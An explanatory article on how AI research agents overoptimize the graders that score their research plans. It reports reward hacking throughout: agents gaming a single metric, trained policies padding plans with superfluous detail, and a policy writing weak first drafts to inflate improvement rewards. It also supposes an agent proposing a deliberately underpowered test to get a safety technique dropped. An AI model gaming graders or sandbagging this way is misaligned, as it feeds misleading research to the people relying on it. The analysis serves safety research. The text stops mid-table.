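# Overoptimization of plan graders by AI research agents

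## What a plan grader is, and what makes a plan informative

AI research agents are systems built on language models that do parts of a scientist's work, such as proposing hypotheses, designing experiments, writing and running code, and drafting papers. Most of that work starts from a research plan, a proposal of hypotheses, methods, experiments and analyses written before the research is done. A plan grader is any model or person that scores a research plan from its text. Since 2025, several groups have trained language models on these scores, so that a high grade for one plan makes the model more likely to write similar plans later.

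The grade is a proxy for how much people would learn from the study if someone carried it out, which nobody can observe yet. Overoptimization means optimizing for such a score so heavily that it keeps rising while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. A research agent would then write plans that look more and more rigorous, but people would learn no more from the studies than before, or would learn less.

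### Why anyone would reward a plan

The obvious alternative is to reward results, as science has long done. Academic success depends at least as much on novel, statistically significant findings as on rigorous practice. The *Special Issue Introduction* to a trial of new publishing rules in political science discusses this as the "results paradox". Rewarding results this way discourages researchers from submitting null results (findings of no effect) and journals from printing them. It can also encourage p-hacking, where a researcher adjusts the analysis until the desired result appears. If publications go to positive findings, researchers also have less reason to run careful controls, since a control that might expose a finding as an artifact can only reduce their chance of publishing.

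*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) reports a similar bias in two AI research agents, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each has an internal reward mechanism that picks which experiments to report. The researchers took five candidate studies that ranked from best to worst on every measure, then reversed their scores on the test set (data that researchers should hold back for one final check), so that the study with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. Both mechanisms favored studies with strong test scores even when their other results were weak. Scoring results more directly can lead to reward hacking, which means raising a score in ways its designers did not intend. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes research agents that did this when scored on a single metric. Capping the number of submissions suppressed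 the hacks only at very strict limits, around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

Journals have tried rewarding a study's design instead of its results. In registered reports, reviewers judge the question and the method before the data exist, and the journal then accepts the study in principle. Under the rules in the Center for Open Science's *Registered Reports*, the journal may not revoke that acceptance because of how the results turn out. Chris Chambers, who chairs the committee behind the format, says that the incentive for authors shifts "from producing the most beautiful story to the most accurate one". An editorial in *Neurobiology of Language* makes the same point about null results, arguing that nobody gains by squeezing weak positive findings out of the data when positive findings aren't rewarded. The format seems to change what journals publish. According to *Challenges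 for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, negative results are far more common in registered reports than in comparable articles.

Applying this idea to AI agents is appealing, partly for practical reasons. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) point out in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* that experiments are slow and expensive, that medicine has no faithful simulator to run them in, and that acting on the flawed plans of a half-trained model would raise ethical problems. They wanted a grader that could find flaws in a plan before the experiment starts, as a supervisor often can with a student's plan.

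The analogy is imperfect, though, because the author of a registered report still has to run the study, and the journal can still reject the paper if the experiment fails its own quality checks. A model that trains on plan grades receives its whole reward once the plan is graded.

### The grading loop

In Goel and colleagues' system, the loop starts with a research goal. A language model reads a published paper and describes the problem the researchers faced, including their constraints. From the same paper, it writes a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader checks one by one. After filtering, each goal has its own ten criteria. For example, one goal is to improve the documentation that language models rely on when they use software tools. Two of its criteria require the process to be fully automatic and to have a rule for when to stop revising.

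The policy (the model in training) sees the goal but not the rubric. It can reason at any length before it answers, but the plan must stay within 750 words.

Next comes the training grader, the grader whose scores are the reward. Here it is a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before training. A model can usefully grade its equal in this setup because it holds the rubric and a reference solution from the paper, and checking a plan against those is easier than writing one. For each criterion the grader lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines cover matters such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and wasted effort. A criterion counts as satisfied only if the list comes back empty, and the reward is

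reward = (criteria satisfied ÷ criteria in the rubric) − (1 if the plan breaks the length or format rule, otherwise 0).

The last step updates the policy. In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a reward for each try, and shifts toward whatever earned more. Nobody shows it a correct answer. Goel and colleagues use a version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which the policy writes several plans for the same goal, eight in their case, and each plan competes with the others. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGym*, a newer system of the same kind, compute each plan's advantage as

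advantage = (the plan's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the group's standard deviation.

Training then makes plans with a positive advantage more likely and plans with a negative one less likely. A plan that satisfies seven of ten criteria has a positive advantage if its group averages five and a negative one if its group averages eight. When all eight plans are about equally good, whatever small feature leads the grader to score one of them higher determines the direction of the update, and dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the difference. One pass through the 6,872 machine-learning goals in Goel and colleagues' training set, at eight plans per goal, produces about 55,000 plans, more than any laboratory could carry out.

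Many training setups discourage the policy from drifting far from its starting point by subtracting a small multiple of the KL divergence from the training objective. To compute the KL divergence, one takes texts the trained policy writes, divides each text's probability under that policy by its probability under the original model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. Wang and colleagues keep such a penalty to prevent "excessive drift", while Goel and colleagues turn it off to encourage exploration. The penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it discourages a move toward better plans as much as an equally large move toward plans whose flaws the grader misses.

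Developers also save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training. They can score the plans from each checkpoint with a held-out grader, whose scores are used only as a check and not in the reward. In a held-out expert audit, experts examine a sample of plans blind, and their verdicts are also kept out of the reward.

A grader can also shape plans without any training. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n plans and the developer keeps the one with the highest grade. The grader has no influence when n = 1. At n = 1,000, the chosen plan has outscored 999 others, and any grading error in its favor helped it win.

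### What makes a plan informative

A plan is informative if its possible results would shift belief between rival hypotheses. You can test this by asking whether each possible result is more likely under one hypothesis than under another (information theory provides a way to express the answers as a number). If every result is about equally likely under each hypothesis, the team will learn little or nothing about the question, even if it executes the study perfectly.

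This definition does not favor positive results. *Who needs registered reports?*, in *BMC Biology*, argues that if a question is important enough, so is the answer, "whether it's yes or no". But a "no" is informative only if the study could have found a "yes". The Center for Open Science therefore describes conditions that check the method itself and do not depend on the hypothesis, such as a positive control, where the effect should certainly appear. For the usual significance tests, it also requires statistical power (the chance of detecting an effect of the expected size if it exists) of at least 90%. *Decisions, decisions* says that reviewers of registered reports ask whether the experiments have enough power and adequate controls, and whether they "will … test the hypotheses". The last question is the closest to asking whether the plan is informative.

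A grade can track the quality of the design in this sense. It can also track completeness (how many of the expected topics the text covers) and signs of rigor, such as several random seeds (repeat runs from different random starting values), ablations (runs that remove one component at a time) and confidence intervals around the estimates. Among plans by careful researchers, all three tend to go together, so a grader that mostly responds to completeness and signs of rigor may still rank such plans fairly well. But a written plan can easily have both without having a good design. For example, a plan might compare a model before and after a new training method, with five seeds, ablations and confidence intervals throughout, but not give the original model an equivalent amount of ordinary training. No result could then separate the benefit of the method from the benefit of training longer.

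Adding "we will run five seeds" to a plan takes only a few words, and the computing time is needed only after the plan is graded. Working out which comparison would separate two explanations is harder, but it may take up only one sentence of the finished plan, where a grader can miss it. Goel and colleagues asked human experts about this directly, in a question on soundness that covered confounders (other causes that could produce the same result) and competing hypotheses. The ten criteria for the tool-documentation goal require automation, scalability, varied exploration and so on, but none requires a comparison that could show the new documentation to be no better than the old. A grader might notice that gap when applying the general guideline against overlooked flaws.

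### How a grade goes wrong

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) distinguishes two failures in which the score rises but the quality does not. In "verifier failure", the grader misapplies its criteria. For example, it might credit a criterion that requires two elements when the answer contains only one, or accept a passage that is on topic but never makes the required claim. In "rubric-design limitations", the grader applies every criterion correctly, but the criteria omit something that matters. A stronger grader helps with verifier failure but cannot supply missing criteria.

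Their own work concerns answers to medical and scientific questions, but it suggests why omissions would be common in rubrics generally. It is easy to list what a good answer should include, but nearly impossible to list every way an answer can mislead. They sorted nearly 13,000 rubric items by what each one checks and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of some content, while 8.6% rewarded verified correctness or the absence of something undesirable.

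Wang and colleagues found omissions in rubrics for research plans too. In earlier datasets, between 11.9% and 34.1% of the criteria could be inferred from the research question alone, so a plan could earn credit by paraphrasing the question, even from a grader that made no mistakes. The goal-specific criteria dealt almost entirely with the proposed method and left experimental design to generic guidelines, which is a serious gap if grading is meant to reward design. PaperGym takes its questions and criteria from different parts of each paper, which lowers the inferable share to 3.7%, and about 36% of its goal-specific criteria concern experiments.

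A rubric that a model extracts from published papers may also miss what those papers leave out. In the position paper *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that AI systems for science inherit a literature from which failed ideas are missing. As a rough estimate for psychology, Chauhan compares a published record that presents about 92% of hypotheses as successful with a replication rate of about 36%. A rubric drawn from such papers will mostly describe methods that worked, and probably offers less guidance on the controls that would have exposed a bad idea early. Chauhan also observes that an automated evaluator inside a research loop determines which hypotheses survive to the next round, so a quality it does not score can disappear without anyone choosing to remove it.

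A model can overoptimize a plan grader without being dishonest. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that agents could produce convincing but badly misleading research even if they are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Training on reviewers' approval removes the errors that reviewers catch, so the remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. Joe Carlsmith also treats evaluation failures as a problem separate from scheming in his essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*. Best-of-n selection is the clearest example because the model does not change. It writes a thousand plans as it always would, and the grader's errors help determine which one anybody reads. Training also makes the policy drift toward whatever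 scored well, even if the model has no intention of exploiting the grader. A policy that set out to deceive its grader would be an additional problem with different remedies.

The prediction that plan graders will fail in this way has partial support. Goel and colleagues suspected that superfluous detail in plans from late in training was fooling their grader, but they judged the plans by grades and expert preference and did not carry them out. The evidence comes from theory, experiments that train models on grades of plans or other written answers, studies that carried out graded plans, the record of human plan review, and tests of defenses such as held-out expert audits.

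## Theory: when selecting for higher grades lowers plan quality

Expected information gain is a standard statistical measure of how far a study's possible results would shift belief between hypotheses. *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (Lindley, 1956) derives it from Shannon's information theory, for experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". A plan can look rigorous and still have low expected information gain, so the measure gives the theory of overoptimization a specific quantity that can fall as grades rise.

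### Informativeness in bits

The measure starts from uncertainty, counted in bits. If a team gives one hypothesis probability p and its only rival 1 − p, its uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This uncertainty is 1 bit when the two hypotheses are equally likely and 0 when the team is certain. Expected information gain is the uncertainty before the study minus the average uncertainty after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. *Optimal experimental design* (2024) equivalently defines it as the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the data.

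The earlier plan for a new training method has many signs of rigor but can't separate the benefit of the method from that of longer training. Suppose the team thinks the two explanations are equally likely, and the plan will show an improvement with probability 0.90 if the method works and 0.85 if it doesn't. A second plan has one seed and no ablations, but it compares the new method with an equal amount of ordinary training on the original model. With so few runs, the result will sometimes be wrong, so suppose it is positive with probability 0.80 if the method works and 0.20 if it doesn't.

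| Plan | Belief that the method works, after a positive result | After a negative result | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many signs of rigor, no equal-training control | 0.51 | 0.40 | about 0.004 bits |
| One seed, with the control | 0.80 | 0.20 | about 0.28 bits |

The first plan returns a positive result 87.5% of the time, but that result raises belief from 0.50 to only 0.51. The second plan yields about 67 times as much information. Matching it by repeating the first study would take at least 68 runs, because n independent runs yield at most n times the information of one. If the missing control biases every run in the same way, the runs aren't independent, and repeating the study may add almost nothing.

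The figures depend on what the team believed beforehand. *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets* (2022) treats the measure as a function of both the experiment and the prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. If the team had already been 95% sure that the method works, the controlled plan would yield only about 0.06 bits. Plans rarely state a prior or the probability of each result under each hypothesis, so a plan grader has to guess them from the text. The first plan's text has more of the features that usually accompany good work.

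### A grade made of quality and appearance

A simple model shows what happens when a developer selects on such a grade. Let

S = Q + A,

where S is the grade, Q is the plan's informativeness and A is everything else the grader responds to, such as completeness and signs of rigor. Put both on a scale where the average plan is at 0. Q has a standard deviation of 1 and A has a standard deviation of 2, so plans differ more in appearance than in substance. The correlation between them is r. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a grader's score in nearly the same way, as true quality plus bias plus random noise.

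Assume also that Q and A are jointly normal, which means that each follows a bell curve and that the average Q among plans with a given grade is a straight-line function of the grade. The effect of best-of-16 selection then takes a few lines of algebra. The covariance of Q and A is r × 1 × 2 = 2r. The variance of the grade is the sum of the two variances plus twice the covariance, 1 + 4 + 4r = 5 + 4r. The covariance of Q with the grade is Q's own variance plus its covariance with A, 1 + 2r. For a plan whose grade is s points above average,

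average Q = s × (1 + 2r) ÷ (5 + 4r).

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning grade is therefore about 1.77 × √(5 + 4r) points above average, and substituting this for s gives

shift in mean Q = 1.77 × (1 + 2r) ÷ √(5 + 4r).

If appearance and informativeness are unrelated (r = 0), selection raises Q by 0.79. This is better than picking a plan at random, but less than half the 1.77 gain a perfect grader would have produced. At r = −0.6, selection lowers Q by 0.22, so the developer would have done better to pick at random, even though the winning plan's grade is still 2.85 points above average.

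In this example, selection lowers quality when r is below −0.5. In general, the threshold is −(standard deviation of Q ÷ standard deviation of A). If plans varied less in appearance than in informativeness, no correlation could make selection harmful in this model.

A negative r is plausible when one model writes all sixteen plans for a goal. Careful researchers tend to produce plans that are both informative and complete, but that pattern reflects differences between authors, and much of the variation in skill disappears when every plan has the same author. The remaining variation comes partly from how each plan uses its space. Under a word limit, such as the 750 words that Goel and colleagues allow, a paragraph on seeds, ablations and error bars displaces one that works out what each result would mean.

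To see how strong this trade-off must be, let k be the care that went into a plan and x the space it gives to signs of rigor, and suppose the two vary independently. Set Q = k − x and A = 2(k + x). If differences in care account for a share v of the variance in Q, then r = 2v − 1, so selection lowers quality only when v is below one quarter, which means r is below −0.5. This condition is demanding, since a 750-word plan usually has room for the sentence describing a decisive control. A word limit can push r down but may well leave it above −0.5. The value of −0.6 in the example was chosen for illustration rather than measured.

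The model is too reassuring in two ways. First, any harm shows up before anyone selects hard. At r = −0.6, grades and informativeness have a correlation of about −0.12 among ordinary plans, so experts who checked enough plans would find the high-graded ones slightly worse. Second, quality in the model cannot rise and then fall as the number of plans, n, increases. Changing n changes only the 1.77, which would be 1.03 for 4 plans and 3.24 for 1,000, and leaves the factor (1 + 2r) the same. Either every increase in n helps or every increase hurts, so under the model a developer who saw quality improve at n = 4 could safely go on to n = 1,000.

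### How quality can rise and then fall

It takes only a small change to the model to break that guarantee. Go back to r = 0, where selection helps, and suppose that one plan in 500 contains a passage that the grader badly misreads. Perhaps the plan asserts that a pilot has already ruled out the alternative explanations, and the grader credits it with every control. Such a plan outscores all ordinary plans, and its Q is −2. The chance that none of n plans is of this kind is 0.998ⁿ, so the winner's average quality is

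0.998ⁿ × (gain from selecting among n ordinary plans) − 2 × (1 − 0.998ⁿ).

At n = 16 this is +0.70, a little less than before. It peaks at about +0.74 near n = 30, then falls to +0.56 at n = 100 and −1.53 at n = 1,000. At n = 1,000, the selected plan is a misread one about 86% of the time. The developer would get little warning, because a random sample of 100 plans has an 82% chance of containing no misread plans.

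*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a more general result with the same kind of sum. Optimizing the measure does little harm when the discrepancy between the measure and the goal is normally distributed. But when the discrepancy follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal, extreme errors are much more common than on a bell curve, and the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top-scoring cases. The grader's accuracy therefore matters most on the plans it scores highest. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same conclusion for rubric graders.

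### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the rise and fall at OpenAI, using language models of the GPT-3 generation. Human judgments of so many answers would have been too expensive, so they used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model (a language model that outputs a single score) as the definition of quality. This "gold" model labeled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs of responses to everyday instructions, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold score changed.

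They expressed the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. With the original policy's score set to zero, the gold score followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

α reflects the gain from early optimization, and β reflects how quickly further optimization erodes that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimization method. The researchers found the formulas by trying different forms on their data. They chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they do not trust it very close to that point.

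The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β) and its height is α²/(4β). The score falls back to the original policy's level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1) and its height is β times that distance. The score falls back to the original policy's level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance.

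Under best-of-n, d grows very slowly as n increases, because the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α = 4β, a value chosen for easy arithmetic, the peak comes at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. Choosing among 1,000 answers raises d only to 2.43 and loses about 5% of the peak gain. Losing all of it would take about 24 million answers. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the policy that the last one produced, and Gao and colleagues found that the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The distance d is therefore roughly proportional to training time, so a developer can go far past the peak simply by continuing to train. However, the same d does not mean the same amount of optimization under both methods. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence for a given gain, but the two methods looked much more alike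 when the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead of KL divergence.

Larger proxies did better, mainly because β fell smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller policy's. Like early stopping, the KL penalty ended the run at a smaller KL divergence without improving the gold score at that divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

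Gao and colleagues also print some of the answers that best-of-n chose for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 it was a confused description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and among 30,000 it was an answer about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores for a single question can fall and rise like this, but the curves are smooth because they average over many questions. The higher gold score for potholes than for the sponge also shows that the gold model is just another grader. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study, which leaves out any mismatch between the gold labels and what people actually want. For plans, that mismatch includes the difference between a design that a good grader would score highly and a study from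 which people would learn something.

Later studies find similar patterns with newer models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fits the reinforcement learning curve to win rates judged by GPT-4. A quadratic in d fits about equally well, so there is little reason to rely on the exact formula. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization in that study and may have made it worse, which is a reason to doubt that a word limit on plans would prevent it.

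Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much optimization a given amount of data can support. In their model quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the grader knows only what it learned from M comparisons. If the KL divergence is at most K, the gain in quality is at most

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit. They tested the predicted effect of M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recording the best gold score that best-of-n reached each time. The peak grew in line with √(log M), which rises by only 40% over that range. With their smallest proxy, log M fits nearly as well (an R² of 0.990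 against 0.992), but growth in proportion to M or √M fits much worse.

The bound doesn't apply directly to a plan grader like Goel and colleagues'. That grader relies on pretraining and a rubric, and it has no equivalent of M, the number of comparisons between studies that proved more and less informative. The result does suggest that better feedback would raise the limit on optimization slowly, so developers who collect more expert labels should not expect to be able to optimize much harder against them.

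### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues also considered why their curves turn down. Independent normal noise cannot fully explain this, because with such noise the gold score always rises with the proxy score, as quality does in the Q + A model at r = 0. They turned to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, and each has a counterpart in plan grading.

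In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a measure also selects for its errors. Suppose sixteen plans are equally good, but one wins because it mentions a "matched baseline", which the grader mistakes for an equal-training control. Manheim and Garrabrant consider the effect unavoidable with any inexact measure, but it is the mildest of the four. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes"). At r = 0, for example, a developer who knows the two standard deviations can divide the winner's 3.95-point lead in grade by five and correctly expect a gain of 0.79 in quality. This corrects the overestimate, but the chosen plan is still worse, on average, than the one a better grader would have picked.

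Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization pushes plans outside the range in which grade and quality were correlated. Among ordinary plans, those with more analyses may well be more thorough, but a policy that keeps adding analyses eventually writes a plan with 40 separate tests and no main comparison. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, there is an 87% chance of at least one positive result when no real effect exists. Like the uncontrolled plan in the first example, this plan will probably report a success whichever hypothesis is true. Gao and colleagues think this mechanism is mostly responsible for the downturn in their curves. Checking ordinary plans would miss the problem, so experts need to examine plans from the checkpoint or the value of n that the developer intends to use.

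The third variant, causal Goodhart, arises when someone changes the measure without changing what used to produce it. Researchers who write that they used a power calculation to choose their sample size have usually thought about how large an effect to expect. Training can teach a policy to add that statement without thinking about the effect size. Best-of-n selection can't do this, because it only chooses among plans the model would have written anyway.

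Wang, Hao and colleagues gave a grader known biases by adding a bonus for particular features, then trained a small model on its scores. On instruction-following tasks, the model was exploiting a bonus for certain words by about step 116, but one for self-praise only by about step 478. Early in training, answers with the favored words had succeeded about as often as others, while self-praising answers had tended to fail. The same pattern appeared on medical questions, though the comparison covers only six runs in all. These results suggest that a policy will pick up signs of rigor more slowly when they tend to come with bad plans than when they look harmless at first.

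Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where the incentive creates the problem, as in the story of a colonial bounty on dead cobras that led people to breed cobras. Similarly, a policy rewarded for including a stopping rule might learn to write one that no result could trigger. They also include agents that already have their own goals. For example, an agent that wanted a safety technique abandoned could propose a well-presented test that is too small to detect the technique's benefit. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems capable of them.

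Theory can give the conditions under which selection lowers plan quality, but it can't predict the size of the loss for any real plan grader. The Q + A model requires values for r and the two standard deviations, the example with misread plans requires knowing how common and how bad those plans are, and Gao and colleagues' curves require values for α and β. Estimating any of these means measuring Q. Gao and colleagues could measure Q for any answer by running the gold model, but for a research plan someone has to carry out the study or ask experts what it would reveal. The estimates would also apply only to the policy and grader that produced them, so a developer who changed either would have to measure again.

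## Experiments that train models on grades of their own plans

Goel and colleagues did not carry out any of the plans their models wrote. To find out whether higher grades meant better plans, they had a held-out grader judge the text of the plans during training and human experts judge it afterward. Both sets of judgments suggest that training improved the plans at first. Only the held-out grader judged plans from later in training, when theory predicts overoptimization.

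### Building the goals and the grader

For each published paper, Llama-4-Maverick, an open model from Meta, proposed up to three research goals, each with fifteen criteria and a reference solution. Claude-4-Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, cut the criteria to ten and helped select the best goal. The machine-learning goals came from papers accepted at two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR. Goel and colleagues also built sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight quantitative subjects. They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on each of the three sets.

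The researchers first trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, to imitate the reference solutions, without using grades. The share of criteria that its plans satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. The model copied the style of the solutions, including their first word, but began to miss requirements stated outright in the goal. Reinforcement learning on grades raised the share of criteria satisfied.

Under the seven general guidelines, the part of a plan that addresses a criterion must

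- cover everything the criterion asks for
- give specific details of how to do it
- have no overlooked flaws
- justify its choices
- avoid needless cost and effort
- raise no ethical problems
- agree with the rest of the plan.

Models small enough for the researchers to run themselves tended to grade too leniently. The researchers therefore told the training grader, the initial Qwen3-30B, to list a plan's weaknesses before judging any criterion, which made it stricter and brought its grades closer to Claude-4-Sonnet's. They also told it not to accept a plan's own claim that it meets a guideline.

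Stronger graders can still miss simple problems. In one example, the untrained Qwen3-30B planned a system for improving tool documentation and claimed that it "requires no human annotation", but the plan relied on a classifier trained on edits that people had labeled. GPT-5-Thinking marked the plan down for this contradiction on the criterion requiring full automation, while Claude-4-Sonnet found no violation.

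### Longer plans and weaker first drafts

In early runs, plans grew much longer during training. Goel and colleagues say this is to be expected, because a longer plan is more likely to touch on any given criterion and language models tend to give longer answers higher grades. They responded with the 750-word cap and its penalty. The untrained model already followed the format more than 99% of the time, so the penalty would rarely have affected it at the start.

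Length caused trouble in another system too. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepInnovator*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on research ideas, which are less detailed than full plans. The model writes a first draft and then revises it several times in response to comments. At each revision, a grader compares the old and new drafts with the idea in a real published paper, scores both for closeness to it, and pays out the difference. If the grader scores a draft the same way each time it sees it, the differences add up to

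total reward = score of the last draft − score of the first draft.

A policy can increase this reward by improving its last draft or by writing a worse first one. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.6 earns 0.4, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 earns 0.3, even though the second idea ends up better. Fan and colleagues saw a version of this problem. Early in training, extremely short first drafts tended to produce larger apparent improvements. Later, the policy wrote longer and longer drafts to keep earning rewards for improvement. The researchers added a penalty for ideas shorter than 3,000 characters or longer than 5,000.

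They also argue that their system blocks reward hacking because it separates the comments from the scores. The policy uses the comments to improve, but they don't affect the reward, so it should gain nothing by echoing them or padding its text. The need for length limits is a reason to doubt that this separation is enough. The instructions for the commenter and the grader also share the same five warning signs, including a failure to discuss computing requirements or the availability of data. A policy that follows the comments therefore learns much of what the grader checks, and it could satisfy some of those checks by adding a paragraph about computing costs. One could test the claim by training a second policy with a single model that both comments and grades, then comparing the results.

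### Where the training grader and the held-out grader diverged

With the word limit in place, Goel and colleagues scored the machine-learning policy with both graders throughout training. The training grader's overall score kept rising. The score from Claude-4-Sonnet, the held-out grader, rose with it until about step 120 (a step is one update of the policy), when the two scores began to diverge.

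Of the faults covered by the seven guidelines, vagueness was the most common at the start, and both graders scored the plans as increasingly specific. After about step 140, only the training grader's scores for specificity kept improving. Goel and colleagues read plans from different stages and found more superfluous detail in the later ones, which they thought might be inflating the training grader's scores. The training grader also scored the plans as increasingly efficient in cost and effort, while Claude-4-Sonnet scored them as less efficient. The plans continued to improve in justification, coverage of the criteria and avoidance of overlooked flaws.

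This resembles the curves that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, with Claude-4-Sonnet in place of their gold model. Unlike their gold model, Claude-4-Sonnet does not define quality, so a difference between the two graders shows only that at least one of them grades the later plans incorrectly. The superfluous detail is some reason to think the training grader does.

Goel and colleagues used Claude-4-Sonnet's score on separate validation goals to decide when to stop training, and chose the checkpoint at step 100. The best step varied between runs, from 100 for a policy based on Google's Gemma-3-4B and 140 for the medical policy to 200 for policies based on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The last two may have peaked at step 200 only because their runs ended there, as did the comparisons on the 4B policy with the 30B grader. Either way, a developer can't safely assume that a stopping point that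 worked for one policy will work for another.

Adding a KL penalty, which might be expected to delay the divergence, lowered held-out grades when the 4B policy was trained with Qwen3-30B as the grader. After 200 steps, Claude-4-Sonnet, the held-out grader, judged that plans satisfied 29.7% of their criteria without the penalty and 23.3% with it. For some guidelines, including specificity, held-out grades clearly worsened late in training with the penalty but not without it.

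The researchers also looked through the plans for reward hacking and noticed none. They reported that training without the penalty produced more specific details and fewer unsupported claims. Their inspection is useful evidence against crude tricks, such as self-praise in a plan, but weaker evidence against subtler ones, because they also suspected added detail of fooling the grader late in the 30B run. A missing control would be harder to spot than self-praise, since the reader has to work out what the study needs before noticing that the plan omits it.

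In the same comparisons, Claude-4-Sonnet judged that the reference solutions satisfied only 24.1% of the criteria, fewer than the trained 4B policy's plans did. Yet each reference solution summarizes a published study, and its criteria came from the same paper. The likely explanation, given by Goel and colleagues, is that Llama-4-Maverick wrote vague summaries that left out important details. A grader that reads only the text can't distinguish a good study with a poor summary from a poor study, and it may overrate a weak design that has a detailed write-up.

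### Criteria that repeat the question

One weakness of the rubrics is that some criteria only restate the research question. Wang and colleagues measured this by giving a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each question with its criteria and asking which criteria it could infer from the question alone. They call the share of inferable criteria "criterion leakage".

| Dataset | Criterion leakage |
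|---|---|
| PaperGym's training data | 3.7% |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 11.9% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.4% |
| ResearchQA | 19.2% |
| Goel and colleagues, machine-learning goals | 31.3% |
| Goel and colleagues, preprint goals | 34.1% |

On these figures, about three of the ten criteria for a typical machine-learning goal repeat something the policy has already read. A policy could raise its grade by paraphrasing that material, but this is an inference, and Wang and colleagues did not observe a policy doing it.

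The leakage in Goel and colleagues' data is partly deliberate, because a good plan should respect the limits its goal sets. In the tool-documentation example, about half of the criteria check requirements that the goal states explicitly. Their grader should reject a bare paraphrase of a requirement, because repeating it without explaining how to meet it violates the guideline on specific details. A paraphrase is more likely to pass if the grader is lenient or the policy surrounds it with plausible technical detail. Criteria that check stated requirements also take up places in the rubric that could have gone to criteria about the choice of controls.

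In PaperGym, a model writes the question from a paper's goal and background, and the reference answer from its method and experimental design. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then proposes ten criteria from the question alone and ten more from the question and answer. After removing duplicates, the system keeps the ten most important. DeepSeek-V4-Flash later judged how many of these criteria leaked. It might miss more leakage in criteria it wrote, so a check by a different model or by people would make the comparison with other datasets more convincing.

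*EvoIdeator* (Sauter, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a related system, trains models to improve scientific ideas using rewards from a checklist. According to Wang and colleagues, it also leaves experimental design to generic guidelines. Such guidelines can require adequate controls but can't specify which control a particular question needs. PaperGym's criteria can, so training on them might produce sounder designs.

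### Higher rubric scores, less soundness

PaperGym trains a model in two stages. The first, self-distillation, uses no grades. A copy of the model is given the rubric and acts as a teacher, and the student, which doesn't see the rubric, learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next word. The second stage is reinforcement learning on rubric grades. Criteria specific to the question determine 70% of the reward, and general criteria determine the other 30%.

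After each stage, Wang and colleagues compared the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, with the untrained model. They used the machine-learning test goals from Goel and colleagues' dataset and asked three language models which of the two had written the better plan. The table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Criterion | After self-distillation | After adding training on grades |
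|---|---|---|
| Overall | 73.6% | 68.2% |
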